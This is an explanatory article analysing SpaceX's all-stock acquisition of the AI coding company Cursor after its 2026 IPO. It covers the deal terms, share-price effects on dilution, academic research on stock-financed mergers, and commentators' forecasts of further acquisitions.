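# SpaceX's purchase of Cursor and the AI acquisition push expected to follow its IPO

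## What did SpaceX buy, and how did the deal come about?

On 16 June 2026 SpaceX, the rocket, satellite and AI company that Elon Musk runs, said it would buy Anysphere, the San Francisco start-up that makes the AI programming tool Cursor, for $60 billion, all in SpaceX shares. The shares had been trading for two days, following SpaceX's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. The IPO was the largest in history, according to CBS News' *SpaceX to buy AI coding assistant Cursor for $60 billion*. The purchase took effect on 14 August.

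Commentators drew two separate conclusions from the deal. Some expected a series of acquisitions, reasoning that a newly listed company can issue more shares and use them to buy other companies without spending cash. Others concluded that coding agents must now be worth more than chatbots, because SpaceX already owned a chatbot, Grok, and paid $60 billion for a tool that writes software. The deal's history matters to both conclusions because SpaceX settled the price in April, while it was still a private company.

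### Buyer and seller

Before an IPO, a company files a prospectus with the US securities regulator to describe its business, plans and risks. SpaceX's prospectus divides the company into three segments: Space, which launches rockets; Connectivity, which sells Starlink satellite internet to about 10.3 million subscribers; and AI. The 3 June version, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), traces the AI segment to xAI, a separate Musk company that SpaceX acquired on 2 February 2026. xAI had absorbed the social network X the year before, so the acquisition gave SpaceX that platform as well as the Grok family of AI models and the Colossus data centres in and around Memphis, Tennessee. The unit is now called SpaceXAI.

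SpaceX had computing power to spare. Its Colossus and Colossus II sites have a combined capacity of about one gigawatt, and in May it agreed to rent some of that to Anthropic, a direct rival that makes the Claude models, for $1.25 billion a month. But few businesses had adopted SpaceXAI's products, and the unit had gone through job cuts and restructurings, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. Most people used Grok as a chatbot, while the leading programming products were Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

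Four MIT graduates founded Anysphere in 2022, and one of them, Michael Truell, is its chief executive, according to Capital Brief's *SpaceX exercises option to buy Cursor for USD60b*. The company does business under the name of its product, so "Cursor" usually means both. Its value rose fast even for an AI start-up. Machine Herald (2026), a news site whose articles are written by an AI model, reports valuations of $2.5 billion in January 2025, $9 billion in May and $29.3 billion in November, including the money investors had just put in. It credits TechCrunch for the November figure. The same article calls the rise from $2.5 billion to $60 billion more than a hundredfold when it is 24-fold, so the site's numbers need some care. By April 2026 Cursor was reportedly raising another $2 billion at a valuation of $50 billion, according to PitchBook (2026), a research firm that follows private companies.

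Cursor had plenty of cash but was short of computing power. Fortune (2026) found in SpaceX's May filing that the start-up had ended its fiscal year with $2.7 billion in cash against about $550 million in liabilities. "We've been bottlenecked by compute," the company said in April, in a statement that AP quoted. AP also noted that Cursor has relied heavily on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose Claude Code and Codex compete with its product. About six months before the April deal, Cursor had launched its own coding model, Composer, which it trained on data from its users. Making Composer good enough to replace the rivals' models would take far more computing power than Cursor had.

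### What a coding agent does

Cursor is a code editor, a program for reading and writing software, with built-in AI. Developers can accept its suggestions for the next few lines as they type, ask it questions about the code, or use it as a coding agent by giving it a whole task to carry out.

Suppose an online shop charges some customers sales tax twice. With a chatbot, the developer has to work out which file is probably at fault, paste it into the chat and copy the suggested fix back into the project. She then runs the shop's tests and returns to the chat with any error. With a coding agent, she types one sentence describing the fault. The agent searches the project, finds that the basket page and the invoice module both add the tax, removes it from one of them and runs the tests. If a test fails, the agent reads the error and tries again. At the end, it shows her the lines it has changed.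 The chatbot and the agent may use the same AI model, but the agent can also open files, run programs and act on the results.

An agent working through a task like that reads and writes far more text than a chatbot answering one question, and processing that text takes computing power. SpaceX made a version of this argument to investors in its prospectus, which describes organisations that have adopted chat tools and are now starting to deploy agents. The company expects "materially higher inference demand" to follow, inference being the running of a finished model. This forecast of computing use leaves open whether agents earn more than chatbots.

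The boundary is blurrier in practice than the tax example suggests. SpaceX lists running code among the features of its Grok chatbot, and developers routinely ask Cursor plain questions. Anyone comparing the two kinds of product by revenue has to decide where to count a subscription that covers both.

The move towards agents also threatened Cursor, which had built its business around the editor. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, an analysis from another firm that researches private companies, describes a shift from AI help inside the editor to agents that complete whole jobs in the terminal, the text window where developers type commands. Sacra reports that Cursor responded by declaring a state of emergency and making its top priority to train its own model. Cursor was therefore worried when SpaceX approached it in the spring, even though it was rich and growing fast.

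### The April agreement

SpaceX obtained a purchase option, which gave it the right, but not the obligation, to acquire Cursor for $60 billion later in the year. Alternatively, it could pay $10 billion for the work the companies were doing together. SpaceX announced the arrangement in a post on X on 21 April. (Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) is dated 22 April because its time stamp uses universal time.) The post came before a New York Times report that treated the acquisition as complete, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX secures option to buy AI coding startup Cursor for $60B*. Cursor's statement described a partnership and, as AP noted, did not mention a possible sale.

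The prospectus describes two contracts. Under a compute agreement, SpaceX would supply Cursor with computing capacity and the companies would work on AI models together. Under an option agreement, SpaceX could buy the whole company. The $10 billion combined a $1.5 billion termination fee under the option agreement with an $8.5 billion "deferred services fee" under the compute agreement. Both were payable if SpaceX ended the option agreement, or if Cursor ended it because of a serious breach by SpaceX. Some coverage mentioned only the $1.5 billion, which greatly understated what SpaceX would owe if it abandoned the deal.

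SpaceX explained in the same document why it wanted a programming tool. Code is useful for training AI because a computer can check whether a program runs and passes its tests. Developers' work also produces a detailed record of what they asked for, what they rejected and how they structured the result. SpaceX expected this data to improve Grok, and it expected Cursor to bring SpaceX's models to working programmers. PitchBook's analysts likewise thought SpaceX was paying for Cursor's model, data and distribution. None of these reasons depends on coding agents earning more than chatbots today, though SpaceX probably wouldn't have offered $60 billion if it considered programming a minor market.

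If SpaceX bought Cursor after the IPO, it would be an all-stock deal, meaning SpaceX would pay with its own shares instead of cash. These would be Class A shares, the kind it was about to sell to the public. The contract fixed Cursor's value at $60 billion, but the number of shares would depend on SpaceX's volume-weighted average price over the seven trading days before completion. This average gives more weight to days with more trading. For example, if a share closes at $150 on a day when 100 million shares change hands, and at $160 on a day when 300 million do, the plain average is $155 and the volume-weighted average is $157.50.

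The average then sets the exchange ratio, the number of SpaceX shares given for each Cursor share. In a hypothetical example, if the $60 billion came to $300 per Cursor share and SpaceX's average price was $150, each Cursor share would become two SpaceX shares. At an average of $200, it would become one and a half. The higher SpaceX's share price, the fewer new shares it has to issue. This matters to existing shareholders because new shares reduce their percentage stake, an effect called dilution. Someone with one share out of 100 owns 1% of a company. If the company issues 25 more shares to pay for a takeover, she owns 0.8%, but the company now includes the business it bought.

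SpaceX would owe $10 billion in fees if it walked away, so buying Cursor made sense as long as it thought the company was worth more than about $50 billion, the $60 billion price less the fees it would avoid. Cursor had been raising money at that valuation, and PitchBook described the $60 billion as the valuation of the planned funding round plus $10 billion for risk. The form of payment also favored buying. Once the IPO had closed, SpaceX would have to pay the fees in cash, using more than an eighth of what it expected to raise from the public, while the purchase would take only newly issued shares.

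It is unclear whether $50 billion was a sensible figure. The journalist Tully (2026), in *A single new sentence in SpaceX’s amended IPO filing could signal the*, estimated that SpaceX would be paying 20 to 30 times Cursor's annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year rather than audited annual sales. He also thought the fees made the purchase highly likely.

All this weakens the June announcement as evidence of a new appetite for acquisitions, because SpaceX was using a right it had negotiated eight weeks earlier, with a $10 billion penalty for not using it. But the April contract also shows that SpaceX was planning to pay for a very large company in listed shares before it had any, which supports the commentators who expected more acquisitions.

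### From the IPO to completion

SpaceX offered 555,555,555 Class A shares at an expected $135 each. Each Class A share carries one vote, and each Class B share carries ten. Musk holds nearly 92% of the Class B shares. According to the prospectus, he would have about 82.4% of the votes after the offering, while all Class A shares together, including his own, would carry 11.5%. SpaceX could therefore buy a company with Class A stock without putting his control at risk.

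At $135 a share, the offering comes to $75 billion, the figure most accounts give for the sum raised. In its prospectus, SpaceX expected to receive $74.4 billion of that after the banks' fees and other costs. The banks could also buy up to 83,333,333 extra shares within 30 days. Buying all of them would raise SpaceX's proceeds to about $85.7 billion. Reports of about $75 billion and about $86 billion may therefore both be right, depending on whether they count the extra shares.

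SpaceX's timetable for investors, in a filing hosted by Fidelity, scheduled final pricing for 11 June and the start of trading for 12 June. The shares closed up 19% on the first day, at about $161. By 17 June they were above $200, and Fortune (2026) put the company's market capitalisation (the share price multiplied by the number of shares) at $2.64 trillion. At the offer price, with roughly 13.1 billion shares of both classes, it would have been about $1.77 trillion.

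SpaceX announced on 16 June, the Tuesday after its Friday listing, that it was exercising its option to buy Cursor, which was sooner than expected. In April, The Next Web reported that SpaceX had until the end of the year. In May, Bloomberg's *SpaceX Is Planning to Buy Startup Cursor 30 Days After IPO* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that SpaceX planned to go ahead 30 days after trading began, which pointed to July. PitchBook's analysts had expected the decision to depend on whether Cursor could use Colossus to train a model as good as its rivals' best. But Grok 4.5, a model the two companies worked on together, came out only in July. Either SpaceX had already seen good enough results in private, or PitchBook was wrong about what the decision depended on.

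The June agreement was still subject to conditions, including regulatory approval. *Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), a notice from Cursor's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, gave the third quarter of 2026 as the expected completion time. Verdict reported from the regulatory filing that the deal took effect on 14 August, within that quarter. Cursor's shareholders received about 389 million Class A shares, according to *SpaceX完成收购Cursor*, TMTPost's Chinese-language report on the same filing.

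## What did it cost SpaceX to pay in shares?

Because the contract fixed Cursor's price in dollars, the number of shares SpaceX owed came from a single division:

shares owed = $60 billion ÷ average SpaceX share price

The volume-weighted average share price covered the seven trading days before completion. If it had equaled the $135 IPO price, SpaceX would have owed about 444 million shares. At $192.46, the closing price on the eve of the June announcement, it would have owed about 312 million. *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that SpaceX had 13.18 billion shares of both classes on 28 July. The shares owed would therefore have been about 3% of the enlarged company at the IPO price, or about 2% at the June price.

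| Average price | When SpaceX's shares stood there | Shares owed | Part of the enlarged company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $211.00 | One report of the June peak | 284 million | 2.1% |
| $201.80 | Highest close, 16 June | 297 million | 2.2% |
| $192.46 | Close on 15 June | 312 million | 2.3% |
| $135.00 | IPO price | 444 million | 3.3% |
| $108.27 | Lowest close before completion, 5 August | 554 million | 4.0% |

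The $211 peak comes from *What happened in SpaceX's first earnings report as a public company* (Nusca, 2026). It differs from both highs in *SpaceX (SPCX) Historical Data* (2026), Investing.com's table of daily prices, which lists a top close of $201.80 and an intraday high of $225.64, both on 16 June. The difference hardly matters here, because SpaceX's existing owners would have given up about 2% of the company at any of these prices.

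### The claims of June

On the day of the announcement, SpaceX's share price made the deal look like a bargain. "In theory, the deal has cost Musk almost nothing," Lazarus (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *SpaceX’ surging stock paid for the $60 billion Cursor acquisition*. SpaceX's market capitalisation had risen roughly $740 billion above its value at the IPO price, and Cursor's $60 billion price was less than a tenth of that gain. Lazarus added that on the first day of trading, SpaceX's market value had risen by the full price of Cursor within hours.

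The Next Web's *SpaceX’s surging stock just turned its valuation into an acquisition weapon* quoted the investor Bill Ackman's narrower claim on X that the purchase "costs materially less in dilution" because of SpaceX's high valuation. He also counted SpaceX's ability to make acquisitions that increase the value of each share as a core part of what the company is worth.

The Next Web turned this into a theory of how SpaceX could keep growing. A high share price means less dilution per deal, which makes the combined company more valuable and raises the share price, so the next deal takes even fewer shares. The Next Web acknowledged that the process could reverse if the price fell.

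Ackman's claim was correct at June prices. SpaceX would have issued 133 million fewer shares at $192.46 than at $135, or 30% fewer. But nobody could lock in that reduction in June, because the contract used the prices just before completion, which was still two months away. Franco Granda, a PitchBook analyst, was therefore right to say "feels" when he told Lazarus that "the higher the stock runs, the cheaper the deal feels."

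The Next Web also pointed out that SpaceX's shares rose on the news, when a buyer's shares usually fall, and took this as a sign that investors expected the deal to add value. The 4.8% rise on 16 June added more than $120 billion to SpaceX's market capitalisation, twice the price of Cursor, so the deal is unlikely to explain all of it. The shares lost 5% the next day and closed slightly below their price before the announcement. Two days of trading in a newly listed company are poor evidence of what investors thought of the deal.

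### What SpaceX handed over in August

SpaceX's shares dropped 16% on 22 June, to $154.60, and fell through most of July. They first closed below the $135 IPO price on 16 July, according to Fund Library's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2026). By 5 August they were at $108.27, 46% below their best close in June.

The last part of that fall came after SpaceX's first quarterly results as a listed company. Revenue beat forecasts, but the shares lost 14%. Patra and Kapadia (2026), in *SpaceX postQ*, attribute the drop to heavy spending on AI infrastructure. Investors were also nervous about the end of a lockup, a period after an IPO when insiders may not sell their shares. On 6 August, about 911.5 million more shares became free to trade, doubling the number available, according to *SpaceX shares rise even as company insiders get a chance to sell* (2026), an AP report in the Jamaica Gleaner.

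The feared rush to sell did not happen, and the shares gained 6% that day (Roytburg, 2026, *How SpaceX’s most-feared trading day turned into a 6% rally*). They gained another 16% on 7 August, reaching $133 (Raghunath, 2026, *SpaceX Stock Gains 16% Despite Key Insider Lockup Expiration*). The rally was lucky for SpaceX's existing owners because it fell inside the pricing window, which covered the seven trading days from 5 to 13 August because the deal took effect on 14 August. If SpaceX had completed the purchase on 6 August, the price would have been the average of the seven preceding closes, about $114, and the $60 billion would have come to some 527 million shares.

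Nordqvist sets out the final payment from SpaceX's closing filing:

- Anysphere's common and preferred shares became 389,289,254 SpaceX Class A shares.
- Vested restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that employees have already earned, became another 1,752,426 before tax withholding.
- SpaceX also took over about 29.1 million unvested units and 44.4 million options, and converted them into awards of its own. Employees collect on the unvested units only if they meet conditions such as staying at the company. An option lets its holder buy a share at a set exercise price.

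SpaceX therefore owed about 391 million shares at closing, or 2.9% of the enlarged company. Someone who owned 10% of SpaceX before the deal owned about 9.7% after it. The company's later share count is consistent with these figures. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 13.58 billion shares of both classes on 15 October, about 399 million more than on 28 July, and the Cursor purchase accounts for nearly all of the increase.

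Those 391 million shares were only part of the payment, so comparing them with the 444 million that SpaceX would have owed at the IPO price does not show that it saved 12%. The $60 billion valued Anysphere on a fully diluted basis, so it covered employees' unvested units and options as well as existing shares. If the 391 million shares had been the full payment, their average price would have been $153, which SpaceX's stock never reached in August. Trading Economics' *SpaceX Stock Price Hits 4-week High* (2026) gives a price of $139.99 during trading on 12 August and a seven-week high of only $149.80 on 3 September.

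Adding the 29.1 million unvested units brings the total to 420 million shares, which implies an average price of $143. Adding all the options as well brings it to 465 million and implies $129. The true figure lies somewhere in between, because an option is worth less than a share. If a share trades at $132 and the exercise price is $30, using the option gains its holder $102. (All this assumes that the reported numbers of units and options are in SpaceX shares, which the trading prices bear out.)

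Prices during the window point towards the lower end. SpaceX closed at about $108, $115 and $133 on 5, 6 and 7 August. Vested Finance's *SpaceX passes its first lockup expiry test with a $500 billion rally* reports a 35% gain over the five sessions that began on 6 August, which implies a close of about $146 on 12 August. If the three remaining days averaged $140, the unweighted seven-day average is about $132. Weighting by volume would change that somewhat, and each $5 change in the assumed $140 would move it by about $2.

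At $132, the full bill comes to roughly 455 million shares and share awards, slightly more than at the IPO price. Even at $143, the most favourable price in the range, SpaceX saved less than a fifth of what it would have saved at the June price. Ackman's point about dilution was right for a few weeks, but those weeks did not count towards the price.

Cursor's owners lost nothing from the slump because the contract fixed their payment in dollars. Many all-stock deals instead fix the exchange ratio at signing, so the sellers share in any later rise or fall in the buyer's shares. With a ratio based on the price on the eve of the announcement, Cursor's side would have been due 312 million shares and awards, worth about $41 billion at $132 a share. SpaceX's existing shareholders carried the whole risk until 14 August, when Cursor's former owners became shareholders and began to share it. The share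 price then rose, and Digrin's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. (SPCX)* (2026) gives it as $143.69 at the end of August.

### Was Cursor almost free?

Even if the share price had held, the claim that Cursor cost almost nothing would still be wrong. Suppose an investor's shares rise from $100,000 to $150,000 and she swaps $5,000 of them for a car. The car still costs her $5,000, because she would have the full gain without buying it. Similarly, SpaceX's $740 billion rise in value belonged to its shareholders whether or not the company bought Cursor. Lazarus's comparison shows only that SpaceX could easily afford the purchase.

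A better test asks what the shares were really worth. SpaceX handed over $60 billion of stock at the market price. If a share's true value differs from its market price, the true cost differs in proportion:

true cost = $60 billion × (true value of a share ÷ market price of a share)

If SpaceX's shares are worth their market price, the true cost is $60 billion, the same as if it had paid cash. If they are worth half that price, the true cost is $30 billion, and if they are worth one and a half times that price, it is $90 billion. Existing shareholders gain if Cursor is worth more to SpaceX than this true cost. A rising share price lowers the true cost only if the price rises more than the company's real worth. If both rise by the same proportion, SpaceX issues fewer shares, but each one is worth more, so the true cost doesn't change.

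The deal was nearly free only if SpaceX's shares were nearly worthless, and most of the people who were enthusiastic in June thought the shares were valuable.

Analysts at Morningstar, an investment research firm, thought SpaceX's shares were worth about a third of their market price, but they still didn't see a clear gain in using them to buy Cursor. In *SpaceX*, a note on the June announcement, they estimated that a share was worth $63 before the deal and $62 after it. They called the purchase "more or less value-neutral", with the dilution offsetting the revenue they expected from business customers. If a share was worth $63 rather than its market price of $192.46, the $60 billion of stock would really have cost SpaceX about $20 billion. Morningstar's estimate fell slightly, so its analysts apparently thought Cursor would add no more than that. This is a rough inference, because the estimates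 are in whole dollars and $1 a share is about $13 billion across the company.

By August the discount had shrunk even on Morningstar's view. At $132 a share, the same formula gives a true cost of about $29 billion. And in the firm's best case, where SpaceX's rockets and orbital data centres succeed, a share was worth $154 before the deal. The stock that SpaceX gave for Cursor would then really have been worth $70 billion. Paying in shares costs the existing owners most in exactly the future they are hoping for. (Morningstar did expect Cursor to help more in that future too: it raised its best case to $169.)

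The stronger argument for paying in shares is that paying $60 billion in cash would have taken more than all the cash SpaceX had. It held $51.3 billion in cash and cash equivalents at the end of September, besides its marketable securities, and its AI segment had spent $15.8 billion on equipment and buildings in the second quarter alone. Selling new shares on the market to raise the money would have been slow and might have pushed the share price down. The IPO was a sale of 638,888,888 shares, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026), and the Cursor payment was about three-fifths of that size. Giving the shares directly to Cursor's owners meant SpaceX didn't have to find buyers for them. SpaceX also acquired whatever remained of Cursor's own $2.7 billion.

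"Almost nothing" is a fair description of the voting power Musk gave up, since the 391 million new Class A shares came with only about 0.6% of the votes in the enlarged company. His economic stake shrank by nearly 3% of its previous size, like every other existing shareholder's.

### Paying with overpriced shares

Companies may buy others because their own shares are overpriced. The standard model of this is in Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny's *Stock Market Driven Acquisitions* (2003). They assume that the stock market misprices companies and that managers can see the mistakes. To isolate the effect of mispricing, they also assume that the merger creates no real value, so the combined company is eventually worth the sum of its parts.

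In the model, K is the amount of capital in the target company, and each unit of capital in either company is worth q in the long run. The buyer pays a price P per unit, and for now the market values the merged company at S per unit. If the buyer pays in shares, the target's owners receive stock with a market value of P × K. In the long run, every dollar of that stock shrinks to q/S dollars, so they end up with q × K × P/S. The buyer's original owners have gained capital worth q × K, which leaves them with:

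long-run gain = q × K × (1 − P/S)

The buyer's owners gain whenever P is less than S, that is, whenever the market values the merged company more highly, relative to its size, than the price they paid for the target. For example, if the target is really worth $20 billion and P is three-quarters of S, the buyer's owners gain $5 billion at the expense of the target's. A cash buyer in the same model gains K × (q − P), which is a loss whenever the target is overpriced. So an overvalued company can profit by buying another overvalued company if it pays in shares and the target is less overvalued.

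SpaceX and Cursor fit that description by one crude measure, the ratio of price to revenue. At $132 a share, the market valued SpaceX at about 56 times its annualised second-quarter revenue. Nordqvist puts the price of Cursor at about 23 times its annualised revenue from businesses, while PitchBook calculated 30 times in April. Both companies' multiples are very high, and SpaceX's is higher. But a company can have a high multiple because it is overpriced or because it will grow quickly or earn high margins. Anyone who expects Starlink to keep growing as it has wouldn't find SpaceX's multiple strange.

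In Shleifer and Vishny's model, the target's owners, or the managers who negotiate for them, accept shares that they could expect to fall because they want to sell soon. Venture capital funds do need to sell eventually, and Cursor's had a good reason to sell in 2026. According to Lazarus, people in Silicon Valley were already predicting the company's demise three months before the deal because it seemed to be losing ground to Claude Code and Codex. Cursor's backers may have thought that their company, rather than SpaceX, was overpriced.

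Buyers that pay in shares tend to have poor stock returns afterwards. In *Do Long-Term Shareholders Benefit From Corporate Acquisitions?*, Tim Loughran and Anand Vijh (1997) studied 947 American deals from 1970 to 1989. Over the next five years, companies that had merged by paying in stock returned 25% less than comparable companies, while those that had made cash offers directly to shareholders returned 62% more. This doesn't show that the stock deals were mistakes, because companies may pay in shares when those shares are overpriced, and overpriced shares should fall later whether or not the company buys anything.

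Pavel Savor and Qi Lu separated the two explanations in *Do Stock Mergers Create Value for Acquirers?* (2009) by studying bids that had failed for reasons unrelated to the buyer's value. Companies whose stock bids failed went on to do significantly worse than companies whose stock bids succeeded, but there was no such gap among cash bidders. The overpriced companies were going to fall in any case, but those that had used their inflated shares to buy a real business fell less.

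Fangjian Fu, Leming Lin and Micah Officer (2013), however, found in *Acquisitions Driven by Stock Overvaluation* that overvalued buyers pay so much for their targets that they lose the advantage of paying in overvalued shares, and the mergers bring no performance gains to make up for it. Such deals were most common among companies with weak checks on their managers.

The two studies differ mainly on how much of the advantage is left after the buyer pays the purchase price, and that is hard to judge for Cursor. SpaceX paid 20% more than the $50 billion valuation Cursor was discussing with investors in April, which is a modest premium for a takeover, but twice what investors had thought the company was worth the previous November. As for checks on managers, Granda told Lazarus that Musk's voting control "removes the last bit of friction" from SpaceX's deals. He meant this as an advantage, but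 that friction includes objections from outside shareholders who think a price is too high.

### When the loop ran backwards

The self-reinforcing loop that The Next Web describes has a precedent in the American conglomerates of the 1960s. These companies bought businesses in unrelated industries, largely with their own shares. Their reported profits per share grew every year, but much of that growth came from the way combining the companies changed the profit-per-share calculation.

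Suppose a fashionable company has one million shares and earns $1 million a year, or $1 a share. Investors pay 30 times its profit, so each share costs $30. The company wants to buy a dull one that also earns $1 million but trades at ten times its profit, so it is worth $10 million. The fashionable company pays with 333,333 new shares. The combined company earns $2 million on 1.33 million shares, or $1.50 a share. Profit per share has risen by half, though neither business has improved. If investors take this for real growth and keep paying 30 times profit, the share price rises to $45, and the company can buy another $10 million business for only 222,222 new shares.

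To maintain the pace, the buyer has to find more and bigger targets, and investors have to keep misreading the result. Burton Malkiel, in *A Random Walk Down Wall Street* (1973), dates the downturn in conglomerate shares to January 1968, when Litton Industries, one of the most admired conglomerates, warned that its profits would fall short. Litton's shares dropped sharply, and other conglomerates' shares fell too. Lower share prices made new acquisitions more expensive, and without acquisitions the growth in profit per share faded, which gave investors another reason to sell.

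If investors in the example stop overvaluing the company and pay only ten times profit, the share price falls from $45 to $15. The original shareholders have lost half of their $30 a share, but without the acquisition they would have only $10. The acquisition reduces their loss, which is the effect Savor and Lu found. Those who bought at $45 do worst, along with the dull company's owners, who swapped a business worth $10 million for shares now worth $5 million.

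SpaceX's version of the loop was much weaker. The company made a net loss of $541 million in the second quarter, so it had no profit per share for an acquisition to raise. The loop also requires the combined company to become more valuable, but lower dilution only changes how the old and new owners divide it. The effect on each share is also small, since issuing 312 million shares instead of 444 million would have left each existing share with a claim about 1% larger. SpaceX's shares regularly moved several times that much in a day, and they fell 46% between mid-June and early August over AI spending and the lockup. SpaceX would have needed to buy about $780 billion worth of companies, paying with shares at $192.46 instead of $135, for lower dilution alone to make each existing share's claim 10% larger.

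## Why did commentators expect more acquisitions?

Lower dilution alone gave SpaceX little reason to buy more companies. In June, most of the commentators who expected more acquisitions based their predictions on what SpaceX needed, what it had told investors and how freely Musk could act.

### Duprey's argument

Rich Duprey, who writes about stocks for the website 24/7 Wall St., made the fullest case for expecting more acquisitions. In *SpaceX Launches Start of Acquisition Spree with Cursor After Historic IPO*, published on 16 June, a few hours after the announcement, he called the purchase of Cursor "the opening move in a broader strategy".

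His argument starts from a shortage of computing capacity. Musk had estimated that all the world's chip factories make only about 2% of the chips SpaceX will eventually need. Power, cooling, land and permits also limit data centres on the ground. SpaceX's answers were a planned chip-making project called Terafab and data centres in orbit. Both are slow to build, but Musk likes to ask how to reach a ten-year goal in one year, and buying a company can save years. Cursor fits this argument because it helps programmers write software faster, and SpaceX needs a great deal of software to build its AI systems.

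Duprey then argued that SpaceX had both the intention and the means to buy more companies. He wrote that the prospectus had presented acquisitions as a key part of the company's growth, so investors knew in advance that SpaceX would spend its new shares this way. And $60 billion was a small part of a company worth more than $2.7 trillion. He therefore thought SpaceX could afford many more deals, and he would not have been surprised to see them "in rapid succession". He named four candidates:

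| Candidate | What Duprey thought it would supply | What SpaceX already had in June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intel | Chip design, factories and packaging | Intel as a partner in Terafab |
| Tesla | Driving data for training AI, and expertise in robotics | Tesla as a partner in Terafab and in Macrohard, an AI agent project |
| CoreWeave | Data centres and AI chips for rent | Its own Colossus data centres, partly rented out to Anthropic |
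| GlobalFoundries | More chip factories | The plan for Terafab |

Duprey had suggested earlier that Intel and Tesla could become acquisition targets on a trillion-dollar scale. He conceded that deals of that size would face regulatory, financial and operational obstacles, but argued that the Cursor deal showed SpaceX was willing to think bigger than most companies. That may be true, but it doesn't remove the obstacles. He also didn't say how many deals he expected or by when, which makes his forecast hard to prove wrong.

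### Other readings from June

Franco Granda, the PitchBook analyst, told Lazarus that the deal "shows the playbook". SpaceX could now buy a company of Cursor's size without using its cash, borrowing or spending its IPO proceeds. Because Musk controlled the votes, it could also "move at a speed no normal large-cap acquirer can".

Granda also thought SpaceX had a defensive motive, since paying in highly valued shares was an easy way to keep Cursor from rivals and worth doing almost regardless of whether Cursor's Composer model ever matched the best. TechDefused's *SpaceX IPO'd four days ago*, an unsigned article from 16 June, reports that Microsoft had looked at buying Cursor and that OpenAI had approached it twice. If SpaceX mainly wanted to block competitors, its next targets would be other sought-after AI start-ups, a very different list from Duprey's.

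Tammy Madsen, a professor at Santa Clara University's business school, didn't expect Musk to stop buying companies, because he had always gone for high risk and high reward. But she had trouble thinking of a next target. "I'm just not sure what else he wants to add to the portfolio," she told Lazarus. She pointed out that Grok was performing worse than rival tools and that many AI companies were forming partnerships.

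TechDefused argued that Musk would want to use SpaceX's shares for acquisitions before their price fell. SpaceX had not yet reported a disappointing quarter, and its shares might never again be so highly valued relative to how closely investors had examined the company. The article cited Tesla's purchase of the solar-panel company SolarCity as a precedent, but Tesla went public in 2010 and didn't buy SolarCity until 2016, so it is a poor example of a newly listed company in a hurry. Musk was also SolarCity's chairman and largest shareholder, which makes the deal more like SpaceX's acquisition of xAI than its purchase of Cursor, an independent start-up. By mid-July, SpaceX's shares were below their IPO price, which by TechDefused's reasoning made further deals less likely.

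Tully had made a similar forecast in Fortune before the IPO, as a warning, because he doubted that the deals would be good ones. He thought SpaceX would be "extremely adventurous in deploying what could be vastly overvalued shares", and he considered a takeover of Tesla a strong possibility. He calculated that, at early June market values, SpaceX's shareholders would give up around 45% of their company in such a merger, in return for a carmaker that had earned $3.9 billion over the previous four quarters. The price would be more than 400 times those earnings.

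### Did SpaceX need to buy what it lacked?

SpaceX's stated plans support Duprey's view on chips. SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that the main limits on AI's growth are physical: chips, data centres and electricity. Its long-term goal for Terafab is to produce a terawatt of computing hardware a year, about a thousand times the present capacity of the two Colossus sites.

But Musk's 2% figure is an odd reason to buy a chipmaker. If it is right, all the chip factories on Earth could supply only 2% of what SpaceX wants, and the rest would have to come from capacity that hasn't been built yet. Intel and GlobalFoundries own only part of that 2%, and GlobalFoundries stopped trying to make the most advanced chips in 2018.

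Intel's engineers know how to build chip factories, which is a better reason to want the company than the factories it already has. SpaceX had some access to this knowledge because Intel joined Terafab in April, but SpaceX and Tesla had agreed only on a general framework and still had to negotiate specific projects, timetables and spending. A buyer who doubted that such a loose arrangement would produce a working factory might well prefer to own Intel. This is the most persuasive part of Duprey's case, though he doesn't explain why a firmer contract wouldn't be enough.

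His claim that SpaceX was short of computing power is weaker. The company was renting about 325,000 Nvidia chips to Anthropic, and it told investors that it had enough capacity left for its own models and expected to sign similar contracts with others. After the first three months, either side could end the Anthropic agreements with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could have recovered those chips fairly quickly. Buying CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, would have given SpaceX more of the computing capacity it was already renting to others.

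SpaceX had a record of building data centres quickly. It says it brought the first part of Colossus into operation in 122 days and the first part of Colossus II in 91, while the industry benchmark for a new 100-megawatt site is about two years. Buying a large listed company can easily take a year, because its shareholders have to approve the deal and competition authorities in several countries may have to clear it. A company in a hurry might reasonably buy a start-up, but if it needed computing power it would probably do better to keep building.

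### What did the prospectus say about acquisitions?

Duprey's claim that SpaceX had presented acquisitions as a key part of its growth is mostly wrong. The summary of the 3 June prospectus lists SpaceX's growth strategies for each part of the business, and acquisitions do not appear in the lists for AI, rockets, satellite internet or future markets. SpaceX's seven AI strategies include earning more from Grok and X, building more computing capacity, putting data centres into orbit and making its own chips.

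Acquisitions are also missing from SpaceX's plans for the money it raised. It intended to spend the proceeds on AI computing, launch facilities, rockets and satellites, with anything left over for general corporate purposes. It did not add, as many companies do, that it might use some of the money to buy other businesses. SpaceX did stress vertical integration, or doing for itself what other companies buy from suppliers, but its examples were engines, electronics and tools that it designs and makes in-house.

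The acquisitions described in SpaceX's prospectus are mostly deals it had already made. It had absorbed xAI, and it had an option on Cursor, which it called an extension of its strategy of vertical integration. It had also agreed to buy radio frequency licences from the telecoms company EchoStar for cash and about 262 million shares. The Cursor passage comes closest to supporting Duprey because it shows that SpaceX was willing to buy a missing part of its business as well as build one, but it covers only one company and doesn't describe a programme of further purchases.

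The other mentions are in the risk factors, the part of a prospectus where a company warns investors about what could go wrong. Companies have a legal incentive to make these warnings broad, since shareholders may sue over undisclosed risks. SpaceX warned that acquisitions might bring hidden liabilities, distract its managers or fail to deliver the expected benefits. Almost any company that had just made a large acquisition would include a similar warning. In another warning, about its AI business, SpaceX listed acquisitions with partnerships, restructurings and staff changes as continuing efforts "intended to accelerate development of our AI capabilities". An investor could fairly conclude that SpaceX had not ruled out more deals.

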